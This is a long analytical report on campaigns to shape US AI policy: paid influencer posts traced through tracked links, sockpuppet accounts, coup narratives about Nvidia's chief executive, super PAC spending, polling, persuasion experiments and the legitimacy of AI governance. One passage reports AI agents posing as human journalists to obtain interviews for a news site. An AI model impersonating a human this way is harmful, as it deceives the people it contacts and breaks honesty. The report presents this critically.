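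The people on the list may well be real, and campaigns of every kind buy advertisements to find supporters, but it is less clear what these people agreed to. In some advertisements, the group asked them to help America "beat China" or keep jobs at home. In another, it said that Congress must act now, which a person who wants strict regulation could also sign. Yet the group supplied a letter for supporters to send, asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". None of these messages attacks safety experts. The list lets lobbyists claim that ordinary people support them, and calling it grassroots without mentioning the advertising comes close to astroturfing.

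The idea also came from cryptocurrency. Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the exchange Coinbase, graded candidates and organised supporters to call Congress, and journalists then found it hard to dismiss the "crypto voter". Brad Carson of Public First, who leads the rival network, called Build American AI's list "vaporware". He has an interest in discrediting it, but Transformer also doubts that many of the people on it are committed.

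### How tracked links exposed paid posts

Urban Legend, a marketing firm, connects paying clients with influencers. Two former Trump administration staffers founded it in 2020. INDY Week's *Sunday Reading*, a summary of a 2022 WIRED investigation, explains that the firm often uses people with fewer than 100,000 followers, who seem more like friends than celebrities. The influencers put the client's message in their own words. Federal rules require them to disclose paid endorsements, but enforcement is weak, so followers may not know the influencers are being paid.

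In November 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, published evidence that the firm had done a lot of work on AI. The account appeared in its publication, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. Its author, Philip Dowdell, found the campaigns through the links in the posts. A typical link works like this:

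1. An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. The reader's browser goes first to a site called mycreator.studio, carrying a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That site passes the reader on to the article almost instantly, so few people notice the detour.

Urban Legend, a third party, counts the website's visitors. It needs to know who sent each reader because it pays influencers by results. An archived copy of its contract sets fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation.

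Dowdell then gave evidence that the site in the middle, mycreator.studio, belongs to Urban Legend. In 2021, links from another web address were already passing through mycreator.studio, and in 2022 WIRED identified that address as one the firm used for its campaigns. Many of the links also lead to pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none list another source without it. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also publicly invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

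That connection let the investigators collect posts that used the site and sort them by destination. They found over 8,000, most of which had nothing to do with AI. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* mentions about 6,000 more they identified through other campaign links. The posts about AI came from over 80 influencers on X and belonged to at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different page. The most recent campaign ended on 10 November.

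The tracked links are strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, and outsiders can check them by following a link and recording where it goes. They are weaker evidence that any individual post was paid for, because an influencer paid by the click earns nothing if nobody clicks, and someone else could copy a tracked link without any agreement with the firm. Model Republic says only that the influencers have "likely" been paid.

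The links also don't identify the client. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. For the other campaigns, the evidence of who paid is indirect. Several promoted Nvidia's letter on open models, an interview with Jensen Huang, or the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia gained from these messages, but so did other companies that signed the letter and officials who had approved the sales. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* acknowledges that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. Urban Legend declined to comment. The day after the Midas Project contacted the firm, the influencers' links had a new address. Cybernews interprets this as an attempt to hide, which is plausible, though the firm may also have wanted to stop outsiders from monitoring its clients' business.

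Jordan Schachtel, who attacks doomers in his newsletter, The Dossier, also works for an organised campaign as a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. The investigation found articles by him among the pages that the influencers promoted. Somebody probably paid for that promotion, but the links do not show that it was Innovation Council Action. It is also not established that "AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers" was one of the promoted articles.

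In Model Republic's breakdown of the themes, the most common campaigns either accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and chips. The rest included attacks on "AI doomers" and general arguments for the industry and against regulation. So only part of this paid material contains the gatekeeper argument. It would be odd for Brockman's network to pay for attacks on OpenAI, and promoting chip sales to China fits badly with Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI, so several clients with different aims probably used the same firm.

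Many of the articles seem to have been paid for as well. Trending Politics filed four of the five it contributed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum, a site that opened in June 2026, published unsigned policy editorials, and every one from its first two months was backed by an Urban Legend campaign. Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and the first tracked link to it existed within two and a half hours. A reader could thus see an influencer recommend what looked like journalism when a client had bought both the recommendation and the article. None of the sites answered the investigators' questions.

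In January 2026 the Midas Project had made a similar accusation on weaker evidence. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes a surge of posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill that would have treated exports of advanced chips to US adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The posts began the day after Trump approved the H200 sales, and some were strikingly similar in wording. This suggests a shared script but doesn't prove one, because people on X also copy one another without being paid. The tracked links found later are better evidence because people can copy an opinion without sending readers through a marketing firm's website.

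The Midas Project has a stake in this dispute. It wants more caution about AI, OpenAI has subpoenaed it, and Dowdell accuses the campaigns' funders of trying "to line their own pockets". It also chose to examine a firm that works mainly with right-wing influencers. Its method would miss a safety group that paid influencers through another agency, so the findings can't show which side pays influencers more often.

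### Paid videos, a false doomer and automated reporters

Build American AI also tried to reach people who don't follow right-wing influencers. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that its campaign had offered creators $5,000 a video. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says in its response, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), that the organisers sought out "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram and that the advertisements were undisclosed.

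The videos were meant to promote American AI and warn about China. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics. The campaign steered creators away from technical discussion of how good or safe the models are, so it tried to change the subject and didn't target safety experts. Even creators who sincerely agree with the message owe it to viewers to disclose that someone paid for the video.

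Two accounts on X attacked the experts directly. Lorenz investigated them with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, so this report and the WIRED report are not fully independent. The report traces an account called "Doomers are dumb" to July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. The account posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began to campaign in public. It then switched to AI and started quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed critic who said he had quit his job to warn people. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

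Jonathan Doomer praised China, opposed innovation and shared memes that encouraged violence to stop AI. Politico later described him as a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future believed its opponents were making. The dates alone could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely because Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy, without denying any connection to them.

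The Jonathan Doomer account does more than any other paid material to make safety advocates look illegitimate, and it is also the most dishonest. Doomers can answer an advertisement that calls them fanatics, but this account supplies false evidence for that claim by inventing a doomer who calls for violence. A reader who had come across it would have found it easier to believe The Dossier's accusation that unnamed doomers advocated terrorist-like behaviour, though nothing suggests that The Dossier was referring to this account.

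In April 2026 Model Republic reported that AI agents posing as human journalists had asked real people for interviews on behalf of The Wire by Acutus, a news website. The site had published nearly a hundred articles, with genuine quotations that the agents had gathered. Its coverage closely followed the policy aims of the super PAC Leading the Future and targeted researchers and advocates who are sceptical of rapid AI development. Model Republic linked the site to the super PAC, but similar aims don't show who directed the site. Deceiving people into interviews with invented reporters is serious, whoever was responsible.

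### Safety groups' paid outreach

Safety groups also pay to reach the public. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, has sponsored many YouTube channels. The Future of Life Institute runs a Digital Media Accelerator, which funds creators who make content about AI and its dangers. Both organisations do this under their own names, and a presenter who thanks a sponsor tells viewers that the sponsor paid. Viewers would still have to look further to learn that 80,000 Hours has depended heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy. A creator with a grant may also make dozens of videos, and someone who sees only one may never hear about the grant.

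Groups that warn about the dangers of AI also test their messages. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, surveyed people before and after showing them news articles and videos about these dangers, to see whether they had become more worried. Companies test advertisements in much the same way. The Observatory published its results, so critics can see which messages it tried, whereas political consultants usually keep such tests for their clients. Publication doesn't make the messages true, and a group that picks the most alarming version of an argument because it works deserves as much suspicion as one that invokes China for the same reason.

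Some of the safety side's outreach doesn't adequately disclose who is behind it. If The Dossier's account of who set up Humans First is right, that group misleads the public in the same way as a purchased list that its owner calls grassroots. The Tarbell Center's paid reporters are a milder case, since the centre names its donors and the newsrooms employ real journalists.

Public First also portrays its opponents as illegitimate. Its spokesman told Transformer that the network speaks for the public "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". The network's own spending eventually exceeded $24 million, much of it on one candidate. The complaint about Leading the Future's money may be fair, but it also applies to Public First.

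Urban Legend's influencers also promoted three articles that argued for caution about AI or for safety measures. Somebody who wanted more caution seems to have bought the same kind of undisclosed posts from the firm, and that client can't be identified from the links either.

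## How the claims spread without payment, and whether they persuade

The last of the Urban Legend campaigns that the Midas Project traced ended on 10 November 2026. Two days later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and commentators began describing his resignation as an attack on open-weight AI. There is no known evidence that anyone paid them. They already had a story about people who want to control AI, and the news seemed to fit it.

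### Eleven days at Nvidia

Huang left after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. The affair became a national security story because she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and that officials were investigating over the possible diversion of chips to China.

The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns* reports that the board rejected Huang's first offer to return but reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump called for it and Vice President JD Vance worked to overcome the directors' doubts. Mint's *Not just Donald Trump, JD Vance used his Silicon Valley connections*, citing Reuters, reports that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence helped determine that Huang was not a security risk. Congress continued to investigate both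 the affair and the chips.

This relates to open models only through Huang, who had led the companies that signed July's letter against restricting them. Commentators who believed somebody wanted to suppress open models could therefore ask who gained from his removal.

### From a worry to a coup

The mildest version came from Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he said that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia "could be a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". His prediction doesn't assume a plot. He had some grounds for it, since two Republican committee chairs were asking the government to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. But the White House said it strongly supported open models, and the chairs' proposal would have left private startups free to use Chinese ones. Lowe has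 an interest here because Y Combinator's startups benefit from cheap models, but anyone can check his prediction by watching what officials do.

The financial commentary site ZeroHedge (2026) went further on the day Huang resigned, arguing that nobody "needed to plan the Jensen scandal" for it to work as well as a planned one. In September the site had accused AI leaders of frightening the public to get expensive regulation and crush their competitors. Now it said that the scandal had given them a villain, and that Congress would find it much easier to restrict open models.

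ZeroHedge cites prices to support the claim about motive. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, an open model, costs $1.20 per million tokens of output, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, about 17 times as much. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, open models' share of spending rose from 11% in January to about a quarter in October. The site also lists restrictions already in place or under discussion. For example, a Homeland Security order signed in July removes DeepSeek from federal systems and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models.

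These figures are good evidence that companies selling closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones, but they aren't evidence about the scandal. ZeroHedge concedes that nothing points to coordination and that US scrutiny of Megaspeed began long before the affair became news. Without coordination, the alleged plot is only that some companies might profit from Huang's departure, as some might when almost any powerful executive leaves. ZeroHedge's argument would apply equally well to rival chip makers, who also stood to gain.

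The site also says that OpenAI and Google did not sign the July letter, although both added their names within days. The error makes the companies with closed models look united against Huang.

The Substack author healthranger went beyond saying who benefits and named who was to blame. *The Coup Against Jensen Huang* claims that the timing of the revelations was "not organic" and that the "deep state", a supposed secret government within the government, had coordinated a media attack. The article ties this to the gatekeeper argument by calling warnings about AI a psychological operation meant to frighten the public "into accepting gatekeepers".

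The article has at least 18 references, but its source for the claim about timing is a Natural News piece headlined "You Are Watching a Deep State Coup Against Nvidia". A later reference leads to the same accusation, under the same headline, on healthranger's own Substack. Three other references are to ZeroHedge, for ordinary news such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Citing real news alongside the accusation makes the coup claim look better documented than it is.

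Although no payment is known, healthranger has products to recommend, including an "uncensored" AI service and a phone. The article also tells readers to download open models and keep copies. Whether or not its claim of a coup is true, that advice is reasonable for anyone who can't risk losing access, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

The most ambitious version appeared after Huang had returned. Aaron Day, writing for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank that began as an opponent of pandemic lockdowns, still calls the resignation a coup. He blames "technocracy", by which he means the idea that most people are too stupid to decide for themselves, so scientists, engineers and now AI should decide for them. He describes a global fight between technocracy and free will, and denies that America and China are really opponents in it.

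Day gives each culprit a motive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on 18 November but has promised to spend about $900 billion, so he expects it to increase its prices, which is difficult while free models are available. He says the government "wants the off switch". His best evidence is the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which led Anthropic to turn off two models, and a later letter that reserved the right to restore the restrictions. He also cites a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. Under the bill, nobody could have released an advanced model, open or closed, without joining an Energy Department programme and handing over the model's code, training data and weights on request. The fine for violations would have been at least $1 million a day.

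A rule like Blackburn's would create an actual gatekeeper, and complying would be harder for a developer that gives its model away than for one with paying customers. Day is right to worry about it. But neither the bill nor the letter connects anyone to the story about Huang, and Day's own chronology makes it less likely that the government staged a coup to remove the leading defender of open models. He writes that Trump learned of Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive late in 2025 and took no action. In October 2026 Trump gave Huang the National Medal of Science, and in November he helped to restore him.

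Day cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio supervised a secret memo about the executive. He could use it to argue that officials disagreed with one another, but it would be evidence of a dispute over China and chip exports, and an article that healthranger cites does blame the "China hawks" instead of the AI companies. The accounts of the same eleven days therefore describe plots with different culprits, and none includes a message, a witness or a payment that would favour one plot over another.

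Cautious and extreme versions of the story were available together almost from the start. Two articles in healthranger's references already had "coup" in their titles on 12 November, the day ZeroHedge published its more careful version. Lowe's remark, the mildest of all, appeared on 24 November, so the dates don't show the story growing more extreme as it passed from one writer to the next. Another site, Freedom Bunker, reposted both ZeroHedge's article and Day's. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so a story like this can spread without a sponsor.

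Even after Huang's return, someone who believes in a coup can still say that it failed, and ZeroHedge's prediction about Congress could still come true. It is unknown how many readers believed any of these claims.

### What the election advertisements talked about

Election advertisements are a better place to look for effects, because the spending and results are public. In a study published by the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns using Google's public archive of political advertisements, and traced the money to the two AI networks through federal filings.

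Koltai writes that the advertisements "often do not mention AI at all". Leading the Future's advertisements for Ben McAdams and Chris Gober did not mention it. Neither did Public First's advertisements in Texas, where one of its committees supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported the Democrat Colin Allred.

The networks had begun this way. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes an early advertisement for Gober whose closest reference to AI was "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China.

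Some of the advertisements may have discussed AI, and online video is only part of a campaign that also uses television, post and text messages. Still, consultants with tens of millions of dollars to spend frequently chose to talk about something else. Koltai notes that distrust of AI crosses party lines, which gives the industry's side a reason to avoid the subject but doesn't explain why Public First avoided it too. Perhaps both sides thought party loyalty would move more voters than any argument about AI.

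Even if every candidate backed by Leading the Future had won, advertisements like these would have revealed little about what voters think of safety experts.

### Wins, losses and safe seats

At face value, Leading the Future had better results than Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won (85%), with two races still uncalled at the time. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won (59%). Public First said it had spent over $63 million, while Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million.

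White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such percentages mislead. The cryptocurrency and AI super PACs won races their candidates would have won anyway, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. A network can raise its percentage by backing candidates in safe seats.

A made-up example shows how much this can do. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance, and its advertisements change no votes at all. The expected number of wins is:

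40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.6

The group would win about as many races as Leading the Future did even if it persuaded no voters. Measuring persuasion would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money.

Individual races have the same difficulty, because something else could usually explain the result.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result | What else could explain it |
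|---|---|---|---|
| House, New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and $13–15 million for him, depending on the count | Bores came second | The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety |
| House, Illinois's 8th district, Democratic primary | Over $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won | Cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped her |
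| House, North Carolina, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won | She already held the seat |
| Senate, South Carolina | About $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost | A national swing to the Democrats |
| House, Montana's 1st district | $590,428 for the Republican Aaron Flint, and over $1 million against him | Flint lost | The same national swing |
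| Governor, Florida | Over $2 million for the Republican Byron Donalds | Donalds won | Trump had endorsed him |

The Bores race attracted the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. Leading the Future's supporters can say that it defeated the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. But Stan points out that Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so New Yorkers who wanted strict rules could vote for either man. Bores's defeat still put a supporter of AI safety in Congress. Spending doesn't explain his loss, because the side that supported him spent far more.

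South Carolina looks more like a rejection of the industry. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national climate so favorable to Democrats that they won in places where they had not expected to compete. Graham might have lost without any argument about AI, or lost by more without the super PACs. Brad Carson of Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, a claim that calls for the same caution as his rivals' count of 41 winners.

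Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion because voters answer a question directly. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. But these votes were about buildings, electricity and water, and a person can oppose a data centre without having a view on who should test frontier models.

Super PACs may also influence politicians without persuading voters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. A legislator who watched the network spend $8 million against Bores might drop a bill even if the ads changed few votes. But the threat can backfire. NDTV Profit links the Bores race to protests by OpenAI employees, after which Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The investor Ron Conway, the network's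 only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Winning doesn't secure a politician's support either. After the network had spent more than $2 million on Donalds, he backed state AI regulation, which its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its Democratic arm, now calls for "federal guardrails". The network may not need many loyal allies, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation can't get through the Senate without 60 votes.

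### What people think of AI and the people in charge of it

Polls measure opinion more directly than elections do, but neither tests the effect of a message. The questions below come from large American surveys. Gold cites the Gallup result, and NDTV Profit cites the NBC one. The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan polling organisation.

| Pollster | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
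| Pew | 5,410 adults, August 2024 (published April 2025) | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
| Pew | The same adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
| Gallup | About 3,100 adults, April and May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules |
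| Pew | 5,023 adults, June 2025 | Are you more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life? | 50% were more concerned, 10% more excited |
| NBC | Voters in the November 2026 midterms | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds said more harm |

The table shortens the wording of the questions. Gallup made respondents choose between rules and speed, which is better than asking whether they favour safety, because almost everyone favours safety. But the question combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may mainly have wanted companies to protect their personal information. It also didn't specify the rules, so a person who chose them might still oppose a licence for frontier models or a ban on publishing their weights.

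The last two rows come from different questions, and the NBC poll covered only people who voted, so they don't show that concern rose from half to two-thirds. Wording can also change poll results considerably. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) cites polling by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, in which AI's favourability was around 50% in 2026, but people who enjoy using a chatbot may still expect AI to harm society.

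People also worry about particular harms. A March 2026 Marist poll, cited by FiftyPlusOne (2026), found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Such worries don't depend on believing that AI will kill everyone, so a campaign could discredit every researcher who warns of extinction without weakening most of the public's reasons for wanting rules.

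The first two Pew results matter most for the gatekeeper argument. Most Americans already doubted both the companies and the government before the large campaigns began, and most also wanted rules. In the same Pew survey, more than half feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The gatekeeper argument works only if people who stop trusting the would-be controllers want fewer controls, but many people seem to reason, as Fight for the Future does, that executives who can't be trusted should be regulated by law. Telling them that Dario Amodei is self-interested may make them more eager to regulate his company.

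Scientists start with more public trust. In October 2024, 76% of 9,593 adults told Pew that they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The question covered scientists in general. Many AI safety researchers work for companies or for nonprofits with a few rich donors, so the public may trust them less than it trusts university chemists.

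Gallup came closer when it asked who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts. If the gatekeeper campaigns are working, that share should fall, because calling evaluators a closed political circle attacks their independence. One poll from 2025 can't show whether it has fallen, and even a second would leave the cause uncertain, because the Hugging Face attack, Amodei's essays and the elections have all happened since.

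### What experiments have tested

An experiment can separate these causes because it randomly assigns who sees the message. Critics of the AI safety field often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential danger made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so such talk could still distract legislators with little time.

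Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the gatekeeper accusation itself. The closest evidence comes from attacks on scientists in other fields.

Ralph Barnes and colleagues, in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), showed 439 students and then 199 other adults a series of scientific claims. Some claims came with criticism of the evidence, some with an attack on the scientist who made them, and some with both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in a claim about as much as criticism of its evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered belief roughly as much as an allegation of fraud. These results suggest that readers may not separate a speaker's motives from the truth of what he says, but the participants were reading brief, unfamiliar claims and had little else to judge them by.

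Expertise is no complete protection. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. When the funder was a drug company instead of the National Institutes of Health, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug fell by about half (an odds ratio of 0.52). If 60% of doctors would have prescribed a drug tested with public money, this works out as follows:

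- odds with public funding: 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5
- odds with company funding: 1.5 × 0.52 = 0.78
- share willing to prescribe: 0.78 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 44%

Some of that caution is sensible, because drug companies have concealed bad results before. But the doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones, so they sometimes gave more weight to the funder than to the quality of the work. Similarly, learning that Anthropic chose what to include in a risk report could considerably lower readers' trust in it, even if the tests were excellent. Readers would probably also discount an influencer's post if they learned that a client had paid for it, which may be why so many of the posts didn't mention the payment.

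Climate researchers have tested a slightly different attack, which disputes that experts agree. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Reading that 97% of them accept this raised people's estimates by about 20 percentage points, while seeing a misleading petition supposedly signed by 31,000 dissenting scientists lowered them by about 9 points. When people saw both, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

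When the researchers warned participants that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, about 6.5 points of the gain remained after people saw the petition. When the researchers also explained what was wrong with the petition, about 13 points remained. The first warning questioned motives, so safety groups that expose their opponents' funding may be using an effective technique, whether or not it is fair. But they can't also report a consensus, as the researchers did, because AI researchers don't have 97% agreement about extinction.

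Seeing a political advertisement once usually has less effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, using advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Voters knew far more about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump than most of them know about METR, so an attack on an unfamiliar evaluator could have a larger effect, though people might also forget it sooner.

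These studies make it plausible that accusations about money and motives reduce trust in AI safety experts, but they don't show by how much, or whether people would then want fewer rules. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing everyone the same evaluator's report on a dangerous model. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read a criticism of the evaluator's methods, and a third would read that the evaluator belongs to a clique that wants to control AI. A fourth would read the same accusation and who paid to spread it. The researchers would then ask separately about trust in the evaluator, belief in the danger and support for mandatory testing. They would need to ask again some weeks later, and to repeat the accusation to some participants, because people who follow this argument online usually see such accusations more than once.

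## What would give anyone the right to set limits on AI

That experiment would measure whether people trust an evaluator, not whether the evaluator has the right to decide anything. A legislature can have that right even if people distrust it. Political theorists have long asked where this right comes from, and their answers apply to companies and open-model developers as well as to the experts and officials the campaigns attack.

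### Three sources of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from giving people a say, mainly through elections, while output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from solving problems that people share. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which officials earn between the vote and the result by working competently, explaining their decisions and listening to the people affected.

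A law that requires developers to test new models for hacking ability has input legitimacy if elected legislators passed it and voters can replace them. It has throughput legitimacy if the testing agency publishes its criteria, hears from developers and critics, and has to defend its refusals in court. It has output legitimacy if break-ins become rarer and useful models still reach the public without long delays.

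Schmidt argues that giving people a say and producing good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Voters don't set interest rates, for instance, but many accept an independent central bank as long as prices stay stable. Fair procedure can't replace either, though secrecy or corruption can damage both. On this view, the secrecy of the testing framework that the White House decided not to publish in August is a defect that neither Trump's election nor excellent tests would fix.

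### Knowing better and being in charge

People who want specialists to control dangerous technology usually argue that specialists would get better results. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over others: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient's diet is killing him and still have no right to decide what he eats. This is a better objection than the campaigns' complaint about a priesthood, because it applies even if the safety experts are sincere, unpaid and right.

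Estlund accepts that some people know more than others. But he thinks that anyone who claims power over other people owes them a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. For example, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, so a rule that the best experts should decide doesn't identify the experts. Estlund adds that educated people may share biases they haven't noticed. He also thinks results matter, because democracy's authority comes partly from its tendency to make better decisions than chance would.

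The usual reply is that democracies routinely give experts power. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, and few voters could check its reasoning. But Congress wrote the law that the agency applies and can rewrite it, courts can overturn the agency's decisions, and the president can replace its head. The experts have authority because someone with the right to decide delegated it to them and can take it back.

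This reply works best where voters or their representatives choose the aim and experts choose the means, but with AI, aims and means are hard to separate. Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on hospital networks from 1% to 2%, but also help thousands of small firms find flaws in their own software. Evaluators need expertise to make these estimates, but not to decide whether the benefit justifies the extra risk. An evaluator who reports only that the model is "safe enough" has therefore made a political choice as well as a technical one.

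Being able to take back delegated power is also of little use if nobody can tell when to do it. Legislators who can't follow an evaluation need rival experts, courts and journalists to tell them when it has gone wrong. But power can also be too easy to take back. An official whom a president can dismiss at any moment may approve a model made by the president's friend and delay one made by a critic.

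### Four ways to decide

The table applies these tests to four ways of deciding about a powerful model. Its last column gives each one's best claim to legitimacy.

| Arrangement | Who appointed the decider? | Who can overrule it? | Who bears the harm of a mistake? | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company decides on release alone | Its owners and board | The owners, or the state if a law allows it | Users and strangers, and the company if it loses sales or lawsuits | Results: it knows the model best |
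| A public agency licenses models | Elected officials, under a statute | Courts and the legislature | The public if it is too lax, developers and would-be users if it is too strict | An indirect say, and open procedure |
| Third-party evaluators work inside the company | The company that invites them | The company, which still decides on release | The same people as when the company decides alone | Procedure: outsiders can check what the company claims |
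| A developer releases the weights to everyone | The developer's owners and board | Nobody, once copies have spread | Anyone whom a user of the model attacks | Results: wide use and no single controller |

Only licensing gives the people who may be harmed by a mistake a formal say, and even then only through their representatives. This is the strongest argument for a licensing agency, but it doesn't make every agency legitimate. One that worked in secret, or approved whatever the largest company wanted, would have little claim to legitimacy beyond having been created by elected representatives.

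Estlund's question also fits some of the four arrangements better than others. An agency that refuses a licence is giving an order, so it has to justify its right to command. A company that releases a model doesn't order anyone to do anything, but it has to justify exposing people to a risk they didn't choose.

### Open release as a decision

Critics of open weights complain that a few managers decide for everyone when they publish a model. The best answer from defenders is that publishing gives people an option, as publishing a chemistry textbook does, and that whoever misuses the model is to blame for the misuse. They can add that these managers exercise power once and then give it up, while the owner of a closed model can keep changing the terms for years. A company that withholds a model also decides for many people, including patients and programmers it might have helped.

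These are good answers, but a company needs stronger evidence to release a model than to wait, because it can end a delay and can't take back a release. How much stronger depends on what other developers have already released. Managers who release the first open model with a certain hacking ability make a far more consequential decision than those who release the tenth, because the tenth adds little danger.

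Ball, who published a proposal for private oversight in 2025, took a similar view. He thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks at the time, but that this could change. He described the decision as both technical and political, and as one of the decisions a system of governance exists to make.

### Evaluators chosen by the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would report incidents and help assess both how a company trains its models and the finished product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can also check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. He wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while they wait for laws, and expects this to go better if evaluators can verify compliance.

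Developers and evaluators then negotiated over the evaluators' independence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work.

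According to Reuters, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR may publicly dispute any redactions Anthropic requires, but may not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

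Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also talking to Hugging Face, which signed the July letter defending open models and so would bring a different outlook. But as part of Nvidia, Hugging Face would have a commercial interest of its own.

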